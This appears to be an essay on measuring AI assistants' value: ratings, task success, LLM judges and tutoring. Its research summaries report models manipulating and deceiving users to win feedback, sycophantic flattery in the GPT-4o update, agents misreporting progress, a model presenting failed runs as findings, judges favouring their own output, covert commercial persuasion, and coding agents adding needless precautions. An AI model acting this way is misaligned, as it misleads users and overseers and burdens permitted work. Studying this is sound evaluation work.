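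Acting on advice is a stronger sign of approval than rating it highly, but it may not indicate a benefit either. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that participants readily followed an AI's advice on personal matters, but were no better off in the long run than people who had only had casual conversations with one. Approval and benefit did go together in another of the study's comparisons. People whose AI had detailed information about them followed its advice more often, and reported higher well-being two to three weeks later, than people with a non-personalised AI.

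### Steering that users don't notice

A user can be satisfied with a choice that somebody else made for them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or one of several chat assistants. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. After picking, readers could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let everyone choose again.

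| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
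| The same, model told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

An operator would not have detected the steering from satisfaction ratings. Readers in every chat version, including those the model pushed towards sponsored books, were more satisfied than readers who used search. The chat format probably explains the higher ratings, because they also appeared in the version without persuasion. Chat readers were no more confident than search users that their book suited them, and no version differed significantly in how many people kept their book when offered the dollar.

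It is harder to say whether the steering harmed these readers. Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 points over the chat version without it, so at least a third of readers ended up with a different book from the one they would have picked. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so there was no reason to expect them to suit anyone better, but one thriller may be about as good as another. The reveal comes closest to a test of considered interests, since it gave people a fact they lacked and let them reconsider. Roughly a third of readers had kept their book, and that share fell by 5 points, so on balance about one in seven of them changed their minds, while most stood by a choice they now knew the model had influenced. Some of those who changed their minds may have been reacting to the trick more than to the book.

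### Approval and regret in real conversations

Experiments like these create the harm they study, so they can't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for three risks: that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, that the user was leaving moral judgements to the AI, and that the user was leaving it to decide actions that should express their own values. In a typical case of the last kind, a user asked what to text a romantic partner, sent the AI's wording unchanged and came back to ask what to say next.

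Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. These figures are approximate because a language model labelled the conversations, using a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its labels fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

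Sharma and colleagues measured approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, and to those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Approval was well below average only where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values.

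Users evidently give lower ratings for some harms that they notice. People who had sent an AI's message and regretted it wrote things like "it wasn't me", whereas most people who had adopted a false belief showed no sign of doubting it. However, the low ratings for regretted actions are partly a result of the method. Sharma and colleagues identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret in the conversation, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up.

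They also give reasons for caution about the higher ratings. The data include only people who chose to rate, who may differ from other users. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it may reflect something other than the risky part. There is also no record of how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A difference in topics is a less likely explanation, because the pattern held within every topic they examined.

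Alternatively, Sharma and colleagues suggest, people may have a robust desire to defer. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients defer to doctors and some adults willingly hand authority to others. If a user would still want to hand over a decision after thinking it through, the thumbs-up accurately reflects their considered interests. A single conversation can't show whether they would, so it would be more informative to ask the same users some weeks later whether they were glad they handed over the decision.

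Such cases are uncommon, so they barely affect average approval. Suppose users approve of 80% of ordinary conversations and 90% of risky ones, and the share of risky conversations doubles from 2% to 4%. Overall approval would rise from 80.2% to 80.4%, which would look to the operator like a slight improvement.

### What happens when the signal becomes a target

In all of these cases, researchers only observed how people reacted. Ratings become less reliable as evidence when a developer also trains the system to earn them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

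The mechanism is easiest to follow if you treat a rating as the sum of two parts:

R = V + F

V is how well the answer serves the user, and F is how much it pleases the user for other reasons, such as flattery. Training compares many possible answers and makes the highly rated ones more likely. If the relationships between these quantities are roughly linear, the gain in V for each extra point of rating is

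(Var(V) + Cov(V, F)) / Var(R)

Var is the variance, which measures how widely the possible answers differ, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative if more flattering answers tend to serve users less well.

An early model's answers might vary a great deal in real benefit (Var(V) = 4) and less in flattery (Var(F) = 1), with no covariance between the two. Each extra point of rating then brings 4 / 5 = 0.8 points of benefit, so training on ratings works well. Once training has removed the obvious faults, the answers are more alike in quality, and Var(V) might fall to 0.25. Each extra point of rating then brings only 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 points of benefit, and the rest is flattery. If flattery also requires leaving out criticism that the user needs, the covariance might be −0.4. Each extra point of rating then changes the benefit by (0.25 − 0.4) / (0.25 + 1 − 0.8) = −0.33 points, which leaves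 the user worse off.

The users and the rating button stay the same throughout this example. A developer who checked at the start would have correctly found that high ratings went with good answers. But the developer's own training of the system then reversed that relationship, so the developer would be wrong to keep relying on it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated an extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from users simulated by other language models, and the trained models learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get better feedback. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average over all users would have concealed the problem. Additional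 safety training, or using a language model to filter out bad examples, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The study showed that this can happen, but it used simulated users and models that are small by current standards, so it didn't establish that this happens in real products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a real case that followed within months. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had seemed beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

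Before release, the combined model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not looking specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the model.

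The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift toward it. OpenAI published no experiment with the thumbs reward removed, so how much that reward contributed is uncertain. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases.

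OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the product. The company had also trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so the model would have scored well whether it had become more useful or only better at pleasing people.

OpenAI promised several changes. It would:

- treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good;
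- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions;
- offer some users an optional early trial so that they could comment directly;
- announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with faults users discover later, such as bad advice they tried out, but it would help less with false beliefs they never come to doubt.

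Later evidence suggests that developers can reduce the problem without eliminating it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, that Anthropic had built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best from progressively larger sets, which imitates stronger training. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed as the sets grew, so the preference model did little to reward or discourage them. The raw thumbs data would have led one to expect a worse result. The prompts were artificial and the labelling was noisy.

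### Keeping a separate measure

An operator that trains on a signal therefore also needs a measure that it does not train on and that would not rise just because the system got better at pleasing people. For GPT-4o, this could have been a test of whether the model keeps a correct answer when a user objects, or whether its opinion of an essay depends on who claims to have written it. Naveed and Fain used tests of both kinds. If ratings rise and results on such a test hold steady or improve, the simplest explanation is that the system got better, but if the results fall, the operator has reason to suspect flattery.

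The second measure has to be independent of the first. The judge that Hong and colleagues trained on likes and dislikes would not qualify, because it learned from the same kind of feedback and would probably share the weaknesses of that feedback. A test can also lose its independence if the developer starts training the system on it.

Choosing a separate measure raises the worry about paternalism again, because somebody has to decide what is good for users. Kewenig and colleagues scored briefs on the quality of their arguments, but a worker who only needed something passable by noon might have scored them on speed. A disagreement between ratings and another measure is therefore a reason to investigate, and sometimes the users will be right. Asking users again once they know the outcome leaves the decision with them and lets them consider facts they lacked the first time.

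Ratings are still useful. In its account of the mistake, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped alert the company to the sycophantic update within three days, after its own evaluations had missed it. Users can judge many common faults well, such as an answer that is too long or covers only half the question.

A thumbs-down is often better evidence of failure than a thumbs-up is of success, because an annoyed user has usually noticed something, while a satisfied one may have been misled. But the planning aid and the accurate assistant both got lower marks for things that may have been worth having. Someone has to read a sample of the disliked answers to find out how many contain a fault and how many told users something they didn't want to hear.

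## Task success, and who judges it

Users may rate an assistant highly without getting what they came for, so an operator can also measure task success, which is whether the system accomplished the user's task. The measure specifies the standard, who judges and when, because the result depends on all three. A developer may call a program finished on Monday because it runs, then call it a failure on Friday because its totals are wrong.

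### From the system's claim to the user's aim

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a button that exports a shop's orders to a spreadsheet, because the shop's accountant has been copying them by hand. Suppose also that a traveller asks an assistant to book a flight to Lisbon for a friend's 3 p.m. wedding. Each task can succeed at four levels.

| Level | Judge and moment | Coding task | Travel booking |
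|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed | The system, when it stops working | The agent reports that the export works | The assistant reports that it has booked the flight |
| Accepted | The user, on seeing the result | The developer tries the button and keeps the code | The traveller reads the confirmation and says thanks |
| Surviving | Anyone with the records, later | The code is still in the project after a month | The booking still stands on the day of travel |
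| Aim achieved | The user or another beneficiary, once the outcome is known | The accountant stops copying orders | The traveller gets to the wedding on time |

Either task can succeed at one level and fail at the next. The agent may have tested only that the export creates a file, and the developer then finds the file empty. The developer may accept the export after trying it on three orders, then rewrite it a week later because it crashes on ten thousand. The code may stay in use for years but leave out refunds, so the accountant goes on copying. The traveller's booking may stand without problems, but the flight lands at half past two, an hour's drive from the church.

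A system's own claim of success is the weakest evidence of the four, because agents sometimes misreport their progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers its title question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Whether the result survives is stronger evidence, but it can mislead in both directions. The traveller may cancel a good flight because the couple postponed the wedding. The developer may find the export code useful because it shows her that the accountant needs only a monthly total, and then throw it away.

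A gain at one level of success may not produce a gain at the next. Suppose users accept 80 of 100 results and end up keeping 60 of those. A new version writes more convincing summaries of its work, and users now accept 90 but still keep only 60. An operator who measures only acceptance will report a gain of 10 points, even though users now discard 30 of the results they accepted, up from 20.

### PARADISE

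Evaluators also have to weigh success against the trouble it took. In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed a way to do this for systems that people talk to, such as a telephone service for train times. They used satisfaction ratings to decide how much success and each kind of trouble should count, and as far as they knew, they were the first to do so.

Their method starts with a scenario that has known answers. For example, a test user might need an evening train from Torino to Milano, and the right result is the one at 8 p.m. The evaluators compare the cities and times that the system and the user ended up with against this key. They then calculate kappa, which researchers also use to measure agreement between annotators, with the key in place of a second annotator. Kappa corrects for chance, which makes it easier to compare tasks of different difficulty. A system that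 gets 80% of details right when there are two equally likely options has a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. With four options, the same 80% gives (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.73, because guessing would get fewer details right.

Next come the costs, which are anything in the conversation that the evaluators think a system should keep low. Walker and colleagues use the number of utterances and the number of repair utterances, which go into sorting out a misunderstanding. Performance is then

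performance = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − ...

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs, and N converts each quantity to the number of standard deviations above or below its average, so that seconds and utterances are on the same scale. To find the weights α, w₁ and w₂, the evaluators ask test users how satisfied they were and fit the formula to the answers by linear regression. They can then estimate satisfaction for new conversations without asking anyone.

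Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for two train services. Agent A checks each detail with a yes-or-no question ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"). Agent B works its guess into the next question, and the user objects if it is wrong. A understands more, with a kappa of 0.777 against 0.555 for B, but it takes 23 utterances to reach the evening train and B takes 10. In a smaller set of 16 invented users, the fitted formula was

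performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repair utterances)

The total number of utterances was excluded because it rose and fell almost exactly with the number of repairs. B, the less accurate service, averaged 0.44 and A averaged −0.44, but with so few users the difference was not statistically significant.

That result depends on the assumption that success and costs simply add up. In the invented data, the difference between a conversation that got most details wrong (a kappa of 0.19) and a perfect one counts about as much as 15 repair utterances. Someone who arrives in the wrong city probably wouldn't consider that a fair exchange for 15 fewer repairs. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that real satisfaction data might require a different formula.

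The method also assumes that satisfaction is the right thing to predict. If users approve of a system that flatters them, the fitted weights will favor whatever correlates with flattery. The method treats all correct answers as equally good, and Walker and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives no extra credit for suggesting an express train over a local one.

They also warn against applying the weights to other systems, and later work supports the warning. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that formulas fitted to one system predicted satisfaction much better for a service called TOOT than for one called ANNIE, and that the method could not distinguish between groups of users.

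PARADISE is even harder to apply to open-ended assistants, mostly because there is no answer key. A user who asks for help planning a wedding trip has no fixed list of details to match, and may discover what they want only by seeing suggestions. Without a list of possible values, an evaluator also can't calculate how often a guess would be right. PARADISE's cost measures, such as dialogue length, become ambiguous too. A long exchange is nearly always a nuisance with a train service, but may be very useful to a developer working on a difficult design.

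### What developers keep

For coding, researchers can replace the key with a record of what developers did with the code. Baumann and colleagues collected sessions from public software projects whose developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs work with coding agents. Entire links each session to a commit (a saved version of the project) and records whether the agent or a person wrote each line. The first release, in April 2026, had almost 6,000 sessions from 205 projects. The September release has more than three times as many sessions, from 707 projects, and its main results differ from the earlier ones.

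| Measure | April | September |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that a language model scored 50 or more out of 100 for success | 90% | 87.5% |
| Agent-written code that reached a commit | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Prompts where the developer pushed back or interrupted | 44% | 50.2% |

Nearly nine in ten sessions succeed even though developers push back on half of prompts and two-fifths of the code does not survive. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of sessions, the second of prompts and the third of lines. Suppose the developer who wants the export button writes ten prompts, five of which correct something. The agent writes 1,000 lines and replaces 100 of them itself, and the developer deletes another 300. The remaining 600 lines do the job, so the session succeeds with 60% of the code surviving and pushback on 50% of prompts.

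The standards are also looser or stricter than their names suggest. Under the scoring instructions, a session gets 50 to 69 points if it made meaningful progress but left a significant part of the task unfinished or left a known defect. The 87.5% therefore includes sessions that many developers would call half done. Pushback includes messages such as "actually, let's do X instead", where the developer may just have had a better idea. The survival figure counts every line the agent wrote, including early drafts that it replaced. Excluding those drafts raised the April figure from 44.3% to 50.3%.

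The success scores are the least certain of the three. When two of the researchers scored 90 sessions independently, they ranked them in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.76) but often disagreed about the score itself. Their absolute agreement was 0.50, where 1 means identical scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the full set, reached 0.60 against the scores the two researchers settled on. Most of the sessions it scored came from Claude Code, which the same company makes.

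Failed sessions may also be missing, because if a developer gives up and commits nothing, the log never reaches the public project. Baumann and colleagues expect this to inflate both success and survival. If developers abandoned another 150 sessions for every 1,000 recorded, and all 150 failed, the share scoring 50 or more would drop from 87.5% to 76% (875 of 1,150). The opposite error, where a developer deletes the agent's code but keeps its idea, seems rarer. When the researchers checked 100 deletions, they found the code again in lightly changed form in four cases and something similar in another four.

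Part of the 15-percentage-point rise in survival between the two releases could come from a change in how people work rather than progress. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and the share of such sessions grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. In the April data, 59.0% of agent-written code survived in those sessions, compared with 38.2% in sessions where the agent and the developer both contributed. Even if all the April code had come from vibe coding, survival would have been 59.0%, slightly below the September figure, so the shift in working style can't account for the entire rise. The new projects might, as might the wider range of agents, since Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%.

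More code may also survive because fewer people read it. Baumann and colleagues raise this possibility for vibe coding, and their security results make it more plausible. They ran an automatic scanner on the project before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for joint work and 0.12 for code people wrote alone. The scanner covers only known patterns, and vibe coders may build different kinds of software. Still, an operator that measured success by survival would have ranked vibe-coded sessions highest, even though they introduced potential vulnerabilities at the highest rate.

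A commit also shows only that the developer kept the work at the end of the session. It doesn't show whether the work was still there a month later or whether the accountant ever used the export.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Code that survives may still have taken longer to produce than it would have without AI, and developers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether it did. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, yet afterwards they estimated that the tools had cut their time by about 20%.

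That trial is out of date as a measure of how much AI helps programmers, because the models are now far better. Its evidence about self-assessment is less dated, since even experts judging their own work on familiar projects were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Users can therefore say in a survey that a tool saves them time when timing their work would show that it doesn't.

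METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured task success without relying on people's impressions. Participants all had eight hours of working time to shorten the running time of a script for fine-tuning a model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups used AI, the pilot shows progress between models and not the gain over working without AI. It also covers only one task, chosen because it can be scored by timing the script.

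Faster work on a task may not lead to equally large gains in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same team, it would do more than twice as much coding per release. Some of that extra coding may be waste, but each release may also contain more, or finished code may be waiting for people to review and test it. A release is closer to the user's aim than a line of code is, so an operator should expect the largest percentage gains on the measures furthest from that aim.

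### Language models as judges of success

People can't check every outcome in a product with millions of users, so operators often use an LLM judge, as Baumann and colleagues did. The research group Epoch AI made a stricter comparison by giving models work that its staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and judging the results by the standard it sets for employees.

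*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria on average in the October round. The researchers still count this as failure, because they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a colleague had submitted it. Measured progress can therefore differ greatly depending on whether one counts criteria met or acceptable tasks. A model that improves from 65% to 95% of the criteria may not complete any more tasks acceptably, and a small further improvement may then let it complete many more. Epoch AI had dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

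In one failure from that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge that read only the write-up could easily have missed the error, because the write-up gave a clear numerical result.

Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that in the November round, all six models still fell short of the employee standard. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own answers, and were sometimes more biased, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

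This bias can create an apparent improvement. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 60% of tasks, and a judge from another company passes 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Measured success is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. The operator then switches the assistant to the same model as the judge. True success stays at 60%, but the judge scores work like its own more leniently and now passes 50% of the failures, so measured success rises to 74%. Using a judge from another company may reduce the problem, but it won't help with comparisons between an assistant and a person if models generally rate AI-written work above human work.

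Judges also fail when they lack the ability to check the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* argues that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades. Its example is a fake picture of a 3D model, which GPT-5.5 made. To discover the fake, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes, which it won't do if it can't operate the software reliably. The same page reports that the automatic grader for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. The gap is fairly small on average, but the errors matter more if they occur on work that only looks finished.

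### When users see what tests miss

For code, tests are easy to run, repeatable and unaffected by flattery, so after these cases an operator might prefer them to anyone's opinion. But a test checks only what its writer thought of, and users sometimes notice things it misses.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that take needless precautions, such as repeating checks that the project already runs automatically, backing up a file that anyone can regenerate, or asking the user to confirm a decision they have just made. Such precautions are sensible in some projects and pointless in others, so the researchers wrote 200 pairs of tasks in which the two versions differ in one fact. For example, the instruction might mention that a choice is final in only one version. Eight models attempted both versions of every task three times, for 9,600 runs.

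Averaged over the models, agents took the precaution in 48.4% of runs when nothing ruled it out and in 24.2% when the stated fact made it needless. Stating the fact halved the rate, but should have reduced it to zero. The tests rarely caught the problem, since 92.7% of the runs with needless precautions passed.

Developers did notice it. Luo and colleagues had 20 experienced developers rate 800 runs that had all passed the tests, without telling them which model had produced each run or whether the researchers had flagged it.

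| Runs that passed the tests | Satisfaction (1–5) | Developers would accept the result as it is |
|---|---|---|
| No needless precautions | 3.85 | 78% |
| Minor ones | 3.05 | 52% |
| Clear ones | 2.20 | 27% |

Some of the gap could have other causes, because a run with needless precautions may also be clumsy in other ways. To limit this, the researchers compared runs with and without precautions on the same tasks where possible. The developers were also judging problems that mostly lie in the future, such as how hard the extra code will be to maintain, so their ratings are forecasts, informed by experience with such problems. They looked closely at the work, and the rating form asked them to consider maintainability, running time and the corrections needed. A developer who lets an agent write everything and reads little of it would probably give the same runs a thumbs-up.

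The study also shows an LLM judge doing well. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled which runs contained needless precautions, and it agreed with human experts on 96.5% of 200 runs that they had labelled separately. This job was much narrower than scoring a session from 0 to 100. For each task, the judge received a card stating which work was necessary and which was not, and it had to quote the actions it marked as needless.

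An operator could pick a different model depending on whether it measures test passes or developer acceptance. On tasks where precautions were needless, Claude Opus 5 passed the tests 96.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 91.3%. But Opus 5 took needless precautions in 58.7% of runs, compared with 11.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Developers would accept 38% of passing runs with such precautions and 78% of those without. If these acceptance rates hold for both models, developers would accept about 53% of Opus 5's results as they are and about 67% of Sonnet 4.6's. The tasks were built to tempt agents into excessive caution, so the gap would be smaller in everyday work. On harder tasks, the stronger model's higher pass rate might also matter more.

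## Tutors, where the learner's mistakes count too

A coding agent has done its job once the code works, but a tutor can help a student get the right answers and still fail, because the student usually needs to be able to solve such problems alone. An operator that wants to know whether its tutor is improving therefore has to track the student's mistakes as well as the tutor's own, such as wrong explanations and wrong estimates of what the student knows.

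An AI tutor's error rate depends heavily on what information the model has. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a GPT-4 tutor was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answers to 57 school mathematics problems, ten times each. That tutor had to solve the problems itself. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform used in British schools, reports five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a model trained for teaching. In that study, the platform had given LearnLM an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer.

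LearnLM more often misjudged what the student needed. Human tutors checked every message and changed about a quarter of them. Of those changes, 44% adjusted the pace. One tutor described LearnLM asking a child to explain further when the child already understood and wanted to move on.

Fewer tutor errors are always better, and an operator can compute their recurrence rate as it would for any assistant. The learner's errors are harder to interpret. They may fall during practice because the learner is improving, the exercises have become easier, or the tutor is revealing too much of the answers.

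### Estimating what a student knows

Many tutoring programs try to separate knowledge from luck with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It assumes that a student either knows a skill, such as adding fractions, or doesn't, and that each answer is right or wrong. It uses four probabilities:

- K (known): the student knows the skill before answering.
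- s (slip): a student who knows the skill gets the answer wrong anyway.
- g (guess): a student who doesn't know the skill gets the answer right anyway.
- t (learn): a student who doesn't know the skill learns it from this exercise.

After each answer, the program first revises its estimate that the student knew the skill. It divides the probability that a student knew the skill and gave this answer by the total probability of the answer:

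after a right answer: K′ = K(1 − s) / [K(1 − s) + (1 − K)g]

after a wrong answer: K′ = Ks / [Ks + (1 − K)(1 − g)]

It then adds the chance that the student learned the skill from the exercise:

new K = K′ + (1 − K′)t

Suppose K is 0.4, slip 0.1, guess 0.2 and learn 0.15. A right answer gives K′ = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the new estimate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79. A wrong answer gives K′ = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.08, and the new estimate is 0.22.

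If the tutor's hints are so generous that a student who doesn't know the skill still answers correctly 80% of the time, the same right answer gives K′ = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.48) = 0.43, and a new estimate of only 0.51. Programs often let students move on once the estimate exceeds 0.95. A program that still assumed a guess rate of 0.2 would pass a student after two right answers in a row, but with the true rate of 0.8 it should take ten.

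The same quantities show why a class's error rate is ambiguous:

error rate = K × s + (1 − K)(1 − g)

When 40% of the class knows the skill, students get 52% of answers wrong. If teaching raises the share who know it to 70%, errors fall to 31%. Errors also fall to 31% if nobody learns anything and hints instead raise the rate at which students without the skill answer correctly from 20% to 55%. Replacing open questions with two-option ones would raise that rate to about 50% and bring errors down to 34%.

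### Checking the estimate

Researchers can't directly observe whether a student knows a skill, so they check these models by how well they predict students' answers. They fit the four probabilities to some students' answers, then predict other students' answers one at a time, using only each student's earlier answers. In the example with the lower guess rate, the model would give the student a 75% chance of getting the next exercise right after a right answer and a 35% chance after a wrong one. Researchers compare the predictions with the actual answers, for instance by averaging the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

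A model can predict practice answers well, however, without distinguishing students who know a skill from those who don't. Suppose half the students know the skill, and with hints they get an exercise right 90% of the time, while the others get it right 80% of the time. A model that predicts 85% for everyone has an average squared error of 0.1275, barely worse than the 0.125 of a model that separates the two groups perfectly. Now suppose that without hints the first group is still right 90% of the time, but the second only 20%. Predicting the 55% average for everyone then gives an error of 0.2475, compared with 0.125 for separating the groups. Unaided answers are therefore a much stronger test of whether a model identifies who knows the skill.

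The language-model tutors in recent trials rely less on a running probability and more on information available in the current session. Bastani and colleagues gave one of their tutors a list of common mistakes on each problem and instructed it to ask students for their work so far. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and the likely misconception, but nothing about past sessions, so it had no record of any earlier help it had given the same student. In *StudentBench* (2026), which compares AI and human tutors, the AI tutors used a pre-test to write a study plan.

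The accuracy of these judgements is mostly unknown. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proposes that a tutor ask questions to find out which algebra misconception caused a mistake before it explains anything. Its classroom study is still only planned, and its analysis uses synthetic data. Greg Kestin, who helped build an AI tutor for physics at Harvard, told the reporter Jill Barshay that AI was not good at work that depends on knowing a lot about a person, such as what the student has already learned in class. He thought it better suited to introducing new material, where a tutor needs less of that context.

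### Learning curves and students who get stuck

A learning curve plots the error rate against the number of times students have practised a skill. If students are learning, the curve should fall, usually steeply at first and then more slowly. A flat curve suggests that the exercises aren't teaching the skill, or that the program has grouped two different skills under one name.

The average curve can mislead when students stop practising at different times. For example, a class might have 60 quick learners, whose error rate falls from 40% to 20% over two exercises before the program moves them on, and 40 slower ones, whose error rate falls from 60% to 55% to 50% over three. The class average goes from 48% to 34% and then up to 50%, even though both groups improved throughout, because the third point includes only the slower students. Following the same students across all the points avoids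 this.

Help distorts the curve in the other direction. Many tutoring programs count a request for a hint as an error, so that students can't lower their error rate by asking for the answer. But the programs can't count help from a chatbot in another browser tab, which could also lower recorded errors. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studies millions of interactions with a commercial mathematics platform, including the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that were easier and harder to hand to a chatbot, and supervised and unsupervised work, and concludes that generative AI reduced both study time and how much students learned from practice. Students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the conclusion depends on nothing else having changed the differences between these kinds of problem and settings.

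In 2013, Joseph Beck and Yue Gong used the term "wheel-spinning" for students who practise a skill over and over without mastering it. By their criterion, a student has mastered a skill after three right answers in a row, and is wheel-spinning if that hasn't happened within ten exercises. In the two tutoring programs they studied, students who didn't master a skill quickly would probably never master it there, so they evidently needed something other than more of the same practice.

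An operator could reasonably want fewer such students, but generous help can lower their recorded number without teaching them. A student who doesn't know the skill but has a 20% chance of answering each exercise correctly will get the first three right less than 1% of the time. If hints raise that chance to 80%, the student will get all three right 51% of the time. The program would then record mastery and stop offering practice to students who still need it.

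### Better practice and worse exams in Turkey

Practice performance is what students can do now with whatever help they have, while learning is what they can still do later without it. Bastani and colleagues measured both in a trial published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

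In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then everyone took an exam without books, laptops or AI. The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions in its instructions and was told to give hints step by step but never the full answer. Graders who did not teach the students marked the work.

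| Help during practice | Practice marks | Exam marks |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The marks for the AI groups are the average without AI plus the estimated effect. Compared with books and notes, GPT Base improved practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor improved practice marks by 127%, but exam marks in that group were statistically indistinguishable from those of students without AI. An operator who judged the three by practice marks would have ranked books and notes last, although the students who used them did at least as well in the exam as either AI group.

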